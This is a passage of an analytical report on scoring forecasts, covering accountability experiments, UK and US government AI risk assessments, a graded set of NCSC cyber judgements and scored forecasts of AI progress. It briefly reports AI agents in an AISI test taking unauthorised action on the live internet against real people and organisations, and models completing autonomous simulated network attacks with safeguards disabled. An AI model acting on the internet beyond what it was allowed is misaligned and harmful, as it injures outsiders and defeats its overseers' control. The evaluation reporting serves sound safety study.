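Earlier experiments mostly supported process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which process accountability led people to give better-calibrated probabilities, attend more carefully to information and be less willing to keep spending money on failing projects. Psychologists suggested that people who must answer for results become too anxious to think flexibly, and that telling them to be accurate doesn't show them how.

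The review also identifies problems with these studies. Participants who had to explain their process usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good one, so they had to think of a defence that almost anyone would accept. Analysts in a real agency know the approved method and can follow it. Many experiments also treated the two groups differently in other ways. Researchers often interviewed the process group about its reasoning, which may have made people feel valued, while the outcome group sometimes just received a bonus for good results. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, leaving people little time to learn from their mistakes.

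### The ten-month accountability experiment

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer test during the last year of the American forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. They randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to be held accountable for process, outcomes or both. Some worked alone and others in teams. All took the same 90-minute training course and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by the end of 2014.

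The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score. Half of it was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of each member's written explanations. The third group received both scores, weighted equally.

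Chang and colleagues also recruited a separate set of volunteers, some of whom were accountable for how accurate their forecasts were and some of whom were not accountable at all. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages on the 0-to-2 scale, where always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.50.

| Volunteers | What they answered for | Brier score of averaged forecasts |
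|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Outcomes | 0.277 |
| Main experiment | Both | 0.297 |
| Main experiment | Process | 0.330 |
| Separate recruits | Outcomes | 0.282 |
| Separate recruits | Nothing | 0.411 |

The outcome group's error was 16% lower than the process group's, a small effect (0.23 standard deviations). Among the separate recruits, error was 31% lower for people who had to answer for outcomes than for those who didn't have to answer for anything (0.49 standard deviations).

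The second comparison is less reliable. The paper says in one passage that the separate recruits were randomly assigned, and in another that the group without accountability was not. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably does not explain the gap, because in the main experiment untrained volunteers who answered for outcomes did as well as trained ones (0.269 against 0.277). The lack of feedback might explain it, because people who never learn their scores have less chance to improve, whether or not they feel accountable.

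Feedback may also explain part of the difference between the outcome and process groups, because the process group learned what had happened but received detailed accuracy scores only at the end. The result supports scoring either way, since scoring provides both feedback and accountability. But it does not show whether an agency could get most of the benefit by showing analysts their scores privately, without making anyone answer for them.

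The advantage was also smaller for individuals than for groups. The average person in the process group scored only 0.018 worse than the average in the outcome group, and on a second measure of accuracy the researchers detected no difference. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones, which may be why shorter laboratory experiments missed the benefit. People who answered for both process and outcomes were about as accurate individually as those who answered only for outcomes.

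In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended techniques more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Rewarding the signs of good thinking produced less accuracy than rewarding accuracy itself, which should worry agencies that check only their analysts' methods.

Process accountability did improve the sharing of knowledge. The researchers showed participants' explanations to other forecasters and recorded whether these readers changed their own forecasts. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the group accountable for both process and outcomes and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per change was similar for all three groups.

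For an AI safety institute, whose readers need to know why a risk is rising, the combined system looks best. It was nearly as accurate as outcome accountability and nearly as good as process accountability for sharing knowledge. But Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system, and a better process score might have narrowed the gap. Tetlock and Mellers, who co-wrote the study, had argued for scoring before the experiment.

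### What volunteers do not risk

A volunteer who scored badly in the tournament fell in a ranking, whereas an analyst who scored badly might lose a promotion, and the head of an institute might face a public hearing or a budget cut. The laboratory studies suggested that anxiety makes outcome accountability harmful, and the tournament involved very little anxiety. Participants could also leave, and roughly a fifth did. The experiment shows that people can learn from being scored when the stakes are low, but not whether scoring would still help if careers depended on it.

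The volunteers also had unusually good conditions for learning. They faced more than 130 questions with clear answers, most of which they could check within months. An AI safety institute might ask far fewer questions and wait years for the answers. Friedman (2025) points out that many national security outcomes have no clear line between success and failure, so officials may dispute whether a forecast was right even after the event.

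The researchers also chose the questions and required numerical answers, so participants couldn't use the easiest ways to avoid blame. A real institute can use vaguer wording, choose safer questions or stop publishing forecasts, and none of these studies measured how often it would do so.

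## What governments have said about AI risk, and an attempt to score it

Most published government assessments of AI risk lack at least two of the four things a grader needs: an event, a date, a probability and a way to tell whether the prediction came true. The UK's cyber assessments come closest to having all four. A grader can compare some of their judgements with events up to December 2026, but the result depends heavily on how the grader interprets a few words.

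### What the published assessments contain

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its Annual Threat Assessment in March, mainly covering threats over the following year. In the section on AI, the agencies call it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and write that its impact on all industries will increase "during the coming years". They add that AI could aid weapons design and influence cyber operations. They give no probabilities for these claims and describe no event that a reader could later check for. The only future date in the section is 2030, China's target for leading the world in AI, and the agencies do not say whether they expect China to meet it. The section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

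The agencies are more exact about missiles, projecting that the number able to strike the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They give no probability for this projection either, and outsiders would have to trust the agencies' own count, but anyone could compare that count with 16,000. AI is harder to count than missiles, but the agencies could have asked narrower questions, such as whether a Chinese company would have the highest-scoring model on a named test by March 2027.

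The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it is not making a forecast. AISI comes closest to one when it writes that it is "plausible" that the trend "may" lead to artificial general intelligence "in the coming years", but no outcome could contradict that statement.

The report's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks would soon have been wrong as a forecast. By February 2026 the institute had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded its projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With an eight-month doubling time, the tasks models can complete become 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with 5.9 times for a doubling time of 4.7 months. The institute had called eight months an upper bound, which allowed for faster progress, but it had not said how likely faster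 progress was.

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected its hardest cyber test to hold "for a lot longer". If the institute had published a probability beforehand, such as a 10% chance that a model would pass within a month of the test's first use, it could have learned something about its calibration, not only that it was surprised.

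The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a research review written by independent experts and backed by some 30 governments. It says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up sharply. This may be a fair summary of what experts think, but it covers every possible outcome.

Governments' shorter public warnings are no easier to score. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, writes in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* that attackers will be able to exploit software flaws faster and on a larger scale than ever, but does not say by when.

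### A former official's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published in TIME on 3 October 2026. Irving argues that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and calls for a pause in AI development.

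Irving writes, "I'm not claiming precision", and explains that the figure reflects unresolved basic disagreements about AI. The figure is still much more informative than anything in the institute's report. A minister who believed it would treat AI as the most urgent problem in the world, while one who read only that advanced AI was "plausible" might do nothing.

But nobody could score it. Irving thinks people will settle their fate within the two to ten years, but the extinction itself could come later. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to grade the forecast, and if it survived, Irving could still say that the danger had been real. Even with a deadline, a 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens, so the score would not show whether Irving's judgment had been good. The estimate is also personal, and Irving published it after leaving the institute, so it is not evidence of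 what the institute believes.

### The cyber assessments and their headlines

The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, comes closer to making forecasts that can be scored. Its May 2025 assessment followed *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024. In both, the agency says it uses the probability yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". The minister who launched the 2025 assessment said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported, so secret sources do not always prevent publication. In autumn 2026 the agency published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028.

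| Source | Event | Date | Probability | Test of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community on AI | General trends | "Coming years" | None | None |
| U.S. Intelligence Community on missiles | Number of missiles | 2035 | None | The agencies' own count |
| AISI trends report | Past test results | None in the future | None | Repeatable tests, but no forecast to check |
| Irving | Human extinction | None | About 50% | None |
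| NCSC cyber assessments | Mostly general trends, a few events | 2025 to 2028 | Yardstick terms | None |

The yardstick terms often change or disappear before they reach the public. In its annual review of November 2026, the agency judged it "highly likely" (about 80–90%) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the country "will likely face" AI attacks on its infrastructure, which would mean about 55–75%, and its headline dropped "likely". The headline of the NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing" such attacks within two years and gives no probability.

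Something similar had happened in June. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave its judgement that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* said hackers "will" do this. If the attacks never come, people who read only the headlines will conclude that the agency was certain and wrong, when it had only said "likely". A grader would have to score the assessment itself, and for the public to follow the score, the agency would need to publish a number beside each term such as "likely".

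### Eight judgements to grade

Many of the agency's judgements are so safe that grading them would reveal little. Five of the six key judgements in the May 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly". One is that poor cyber security will almost certainly give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, which is nearly true by definition. If "almost certain" is taken as 97.5%, the middle of its range, a correct judgement scores 0.0006. A few dozen of these could give the agency an excellent average without telling readers anything new.

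The leading judgement of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in May 2025 was that AI would almost certainly make "elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient". The agency gave no measure of effectiveness, so one faster step in one kind of attack would make the judgement true.

The eight judgements below are more varied and use five of the yardstick's seven terms. Each has a criterion a grader could apply and a probability from the middle of its term's range.

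| Judgement | Made in | Term and midpoint | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | 2024 | Almost certain, 97.5% | By 24 January 2026, a national cyber agency reports that AI has increased both |
| Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 2024 | Unlikely, 30% | By 31 December 2024, public evidence shows an attack in which AI did more than improve a familiar technique |
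| AI contributes to the global ransomware threat over two years | 2024 | Likely, 65% | By 24 January 2026, a national agency reports that ransomware groups use AI in attacks |
| Only capable attackers gain from AI in developing malware in the near term | 2024 | Highly likely, 85% | By 24 January 2026, no agency reports a substantial gain for novices |
| A wider range of attackers gains AI tools for intrusion | 2025 | Highly likely, 85% | By the end of 2026, an agency reports use by both criminals and state-backed groups |
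| Skilled attackers use AI automation for evasion and scale by 2027 | 2025 | Highly likely, 85% | By the end of 2026, an agency reports both uses |
| Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | 2025 | Remote chance, 2.5% | By the end of 2026, every UK organisation can use AI to defend its systems |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks exist "to 2027" | 2025 | Unlikely, 30% | Depends on the meaning of "development", discussed below |

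These criteria have a serious weakness, because anyone writing them after most of the evidence is in can choose ones that make the agency look good or bad. The exercise is therefore more useful for showing where the wording fails than for measuring the agency's skill.

### Outcomes of the January 2024 judgements

The best public evidence that AI increased the volume and impact of attacks comes from the agency that predicted it. The NCSC (2024) reported this in its annual review, and in a press release, *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, it repeated the wording of its forecast, saying that criminals were using AI to "increase the volume and heighten the impact" of attacks. The agency sees more attacks than any outsider, so its evidence deserves weight. But it was judging its own forecast, and it published no figures that would let anyone else check. Its total number of incidents would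 not settle the matter, because it covers attacks of all kinds. A grader would probably mark this judgement as correct, with little confidence in the size of the effect.

The judgement on advanced uses is more informative. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that these were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". It did not define them, but gave generating advanced malware as an example. Evidence from 2025 suggests that they did not arrive before then. AISI did not test a model that could complete any expert-level cyber task until 2025. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly using AI for "basic malware generation", which implies that they had not publicly progressed much further. A secret state programme could have done so, and the NCSC had seen a "realistic possibility" that some states held enough malware to train a suitable model. But on the public evidence the event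 did not happen, so a 30% forecast scores 0.09.

That sentence covered only 11 months of a two-year assessment. Elsewhere, the agency used "to 2025", "towards 2025 and beyond", "over the next eighteen months" and "in the near term". An event in March 2025 could therefore fall within the period of one judgement but not another.

The ransomware judgement had almost come true when the agency made it. In the same assessment, the agency said that ransomware groups were already using AI to make parts of their operations more efficient. Because the judgement says only that AI will "contribute", even a small effect would count. At 65%, it scores 0.12, which is a noticeable penalty for being cautious about something that was already happening.

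No grader could fairly score the judgement about malware development. In one paragraph, the agency judged that any limited gain from AI would highly likely go only to already capable attackers. But its table of expected gains lists a "moderate uplift" in malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) for the least skilled hackers and only a "minimal uplift" for organised criminals. The paragraph may refer to making these tools and the table to using them, but the agency does not explain this. If the agency had needed to write a criterion for scoring the judgement, an outside reviewer would have found the conflict before publication.

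The whole 2024 assessment also rests on the assumption of "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. The agency defined transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, which leaves a lot of room for argument. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, emerged in late 2024, and AISI dates its faster doubling time from then. If the agency's judgements had failed, it could have called these models a breakthrough and set the failures aside, and a critic could have replied that society had not been transformed. Such an assumption can be reasonable, but the agency needed to say in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

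In May 2025 the agency replaced that assumption with the statement "Technical surprise is likely." This is more candid, but it too could excuse almost any error. The agency said the new assessment built on the previous one but did not say which earlier judgements had come true.

### Outcomes of the May 2025 judgements

The judgement that more attackers would gain access to AI tools had clearly come true by November 2026, so it scores 0.02. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the tools.

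The judgement about evasion and scale is harder to grade because it combines two predictions. The same evidence shows attackers using AI to work faster and reach more targets, but the agency described the activity as noisy and easy to detect. A lenient grader might count the judgement as true because AI helped with scale, while a strict one would require evidence of evasion too. However, attackers who used AI to evade detection would leave little evidence. At 85%, the judgement scores 0.02 if it came true and 0.72 if it did not.

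The agency said there was a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. This did not happen, so the forecast gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0006, but hardly anyone could have expected universal access by then.

Another May 2025 judgement shows why the list leaves out conditional ones. The agency saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change" in security measures. Some organisations always lag behind, so the condition is almost certain to be met. The agency didn't say which systems it meant or how to measure their vulnerability.

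### Whether AI can run an advanced attack alone

The most important judgement in the May 2025 assessment was that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely "to 2027". The agency added, without a probability term, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI model must attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But AISI acknowledged that the simulated company was small and weakly defended, and that Mythos Preview failed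 on another range built around industrial systems. A grader could reasonably have judged these attacks automated but not advanced.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it without human help. According to KBY Technologies' news article *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

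The test still differed from a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no security team to notice or respond to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended. The NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

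Whether the forecast event has happened depends on what "development" means. If it means building an AI system able to carry out such an attack, Zero Energy is strong evidence that the event has happened. If it means attackers using such a system against a real organisation, there appears to be no confirmed public case. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses, and its account does not show that any was both advanced and free of human direction.

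The deadline is also unclear. "To 2027" could mean to the start or the end of 2027. In its May 2025 press release, the NCSC referred to "the next two years", which suggests a third date, May 2027.

| What counts as the event | Deadline at the end of 2026 | Deadline at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system completes an advanced attack in a realistic test | Happened, 0.49 | Happened, 0.49 |
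| An attacker uses such a system on a real organisation | 0.09 if no case emerges by the deadline | Still open |

The first reading fits the word "development" better, and the claim that skilled attackers would need to stay involved was about what AI could do. On that reading, the event happened a month before the earliest deadline. However, the attack faced no defenders, so whether it was advanced is open to dispute. A single score of 0.49 also would not prove that the agency had judged badly. The statement that people would have to remain involved looks worse, because the agency did not qualify it.

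The NCSC's judgement concerned human attackers who use AI, so a grader would also not know how to count an attack that an AI system began by itself. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in an AISI test in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, "targeting real people and organisations". Nobody had ordered them to target outsiders. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident, which does not show that the agents completed an advanced attack.

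After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, it told organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date. That would also apply to its own assessment of May 2025. It added that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of UK company networks. This judgement is harder to score than the May 2025 one that events had overtaken, because "possible" is not a yardstick term and "a proportion" could mean one network in a thousand.

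### What the scores add up to

The table gives two scores for each of the seven gradable judgements. In the lenient column, AI's help with scale is enough for the evasion judgement, and full automation counts only if it happened in a real attack. In the strict column, the evasion judgement needs evidence of evasion, and the laboratory result counts as full automation. The scores for the May 2025 judgements are provisional.

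| Judgement | Probability | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater volume and impact | 97.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Advanced uses before 2025 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Contribution to ransomware | 65% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Wider access to AI tools | 85% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Evasion and scale | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Universal access to AI defence | 2.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Full automation | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
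| **Average** | | **0.05** | **0.21** |

The agency's score is excellent in one column and, in the other, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Both columns use the same forecasts and evidence, and the scores differ only because the grader reads two sentences differently. The agency's supporters and critics could each pick the column they preferred.

Even the lenient average is not good evidence of skill. Someone could have scored a perfect 0 in the lenient column by simply giving a 100% chance to every judgement that continued an existing trend (more attacks, more ransomware, wider access and more automation) and 0% to the other three. The same rule would have scored 0.29 in the strict column, worse than the agency, because it would have been completely wrong about evasion and full automation. The agency's caution therefore helped only if the strict grader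 is right. Seven judgements are also far too few to measure skill, especially since most of them depend on how fast AI improved at hacking.

### Two judgements rewritten

The judgement on full automation needs to become two forecasts, one about what AI can do and one about what attackers do with it. In May 2025 the agency could have written:

- "There is a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2026, AISI will report that an AI model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, without human help or a planted weakness, in at least half of ten or more attempts."
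- "There is a 10% chance that, by 31 December 2027, a Five Eyes cyber agency will state publicly that an AI system broke into a real organisation and stole data or disrupted services without human direction after the attack began."

The figures are only examples, since an analyst who meant 30% by the original sentence might choose different ones for these forecasts. The first forecast would have come true on 1 December 2026 and scored 0.49. The second would still be open. Either could look false if a laboratory or agency did not disclose what it knew. The first is also easy to write now that Zero Energy exists. In 2025, the agency and AISI would have had to agree on what kind of network would count before anyone had built it.

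The judgement that AI would make attacks more effective, frequent and intense needs a measure. The agency's incident team already keeps suitable records. It received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases, according to Constantin. The agency could therefore forecast:

- "There is a 70% chance that AI agents will have carried out part of the intrusion in at least 20% of the incidents we support between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027."

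Twenty percent of the latest year's incidents would be about 67. A share is better to forecast than a total, which may rise just because more victims ask for help. The agency would have to publish its rule for deciding when an AI agent was involved and let someone outside the assessment team apply it. Investigators will miss some cases, so the forecast would cover only detected use of AI. The agency would need a separate forecast for the damage AI-assisted attacks do.

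The agency has since made one forecast that would be much easier to score. In December 2026 it said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will "likely" match the new cyber capability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. If the agency named success on Zero Energy as the test and 31 December 2027 as the deadline, anyone could score this as a 65% forecast. That figure may be too low, since AISI's findings suggest that open models trail the best ones by four to six months, which would put a match at about May 2027. But AISI said an earlier measurement was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

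## Forecasts about AI that have been scored

If an AI safety institute published scored forecasts, people would judge them against other scored forecasts about AI. That record is short and mostly concerns what AI models can do rather than the harm they cause. In it, some of the world's best political forecasters were badly wrong about AI.

### The 2022 tournament

The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Four of the questions that have resolved were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the probability each group gave to what happened.

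| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

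If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so this is closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. The experts did worse on subjects such as climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore be due as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge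 of it.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that even the median was more accurate than simply extending the current trend. An institute's forecasts of AI capabilities would have to be more accurate than that to be very useful.

### The continuing expert panel

In 2025 the institute began monthly surveys of a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and at policy think tanks. Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040, so only those with the earliest end dates can be scored now.

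Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with what happened. The table shows five of the questions covered in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
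| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

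All five forecasts were too low, but the panel's members disagreed widely, and some made good forecasts that the median doesn't show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. The institute plans to find out which members were most accurate and what they believe about other subjects.

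A question about mathematics shows how much a deadline can affect a score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take several years to validate the result formally. If the result holds, the panel's forecast scores 0.16 and Todd's scores 0.86. The panel may have been as surprised as Todd by how soon this happened, but its forecast scores better because its deadline was much later.

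### Who underestimated AI most

Todd's article, published in October 2026, covers about 18 months of AI progress and ranks groups of forecasters. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Todd did not draw the forecasts from a list fixed in advance. The article covers Todd's own informal predictions from March 2025, panel questions that Todd had answered, and well-known forecasts by others. The groups also answered different questions at different times. For example, the AI researchers' median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an important open mathematics problem comes from a December 2024 survey, before much of the recent acceleration. The evidence that most people underestimated the pace of AI progress is therefore stronger than the evidence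 for the ranking of the groups.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is the weakest part of his assessment. He writes that a reader would have done well to expect whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time to take six to 18 months. But 18 months is three times as long as predicted, which is not a small error. Company leaders also make many public statements, often without a probability or a precise test, so their record depends on which statements someone counts. And because they want to attract investors, they have a reason to predict fast progress whether or not they expect it.

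*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI development, is easier to check. Todd cites its authors' estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic's rate that month was about $65 billion.

Forecasters look better in a survey where everyone answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of AI research engineering and somewhat too optimistic about a test of fixing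 software. Their largest miss on capabilities was Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. So people who followed AI closely could forecast a year of progress on most tests reasonably well, although the survey recruited through an AI newsletter, which will attract unusual forecasters.

On one question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public did. Early in 2026 the panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the public test of AI forecasters. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI had roughly matched superforecasters by July 2026, so the superforecasters' median was the closest.

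Todd's explanation of the errors is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% doubles a model's score, so the equivalent gain from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. After Todd corrected both mistakes, the forecasts improved. But a forecaster who learned only to predict faster progress would do badly if progress slowed.

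### Whether harms were underestimated too

Governments care more about harm than about test scores, but few forecasts of harm have been scored, and the results are mixed. In the Epoch AI survey, the closest questions to a forecast of harm were about OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, a 65% chance of the same rise for models acting autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

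The forecasters had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with such weapons. But a higher rating reflects what OpenAI believed its models could do, so the forecast could come true without an attack. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. An institute that relied on a company's ratings to settle its forecasts would have the same problem if the company dropped a category.

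Effects on society have been slower. The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A capability causes harm only if someone uses it and defences fail, so an error in forecasting capabilities does not produce an equally large error in forecasting harms.

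Errors in forecasting AI abilities can partly carry over into estimates of risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. An expert who expects those abilities to arrive ten years later than they do will use the lower figure for ten years too long. Outsiders can check whether a model has passed the test, but not whether 1.5% is right.

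The panel's survey of May and June 2026 may provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

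The survey also asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish its 2026 figure long before it is clear whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid, and therefore which forecast to score.

Even precise criteria can exclude relevant events. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

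### How AI systems forecast

AI systems are now among the best forecasters of ordinary events. Most of the strongest are language models inside a program that breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines probabilities from several models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking one such system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but their accuracy can't be checked until 2040.

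ForecastBench gives AI systems hundreds of questions in each round. Half come from data such as share prices and conflict records, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems was from a company called Cassi AI.

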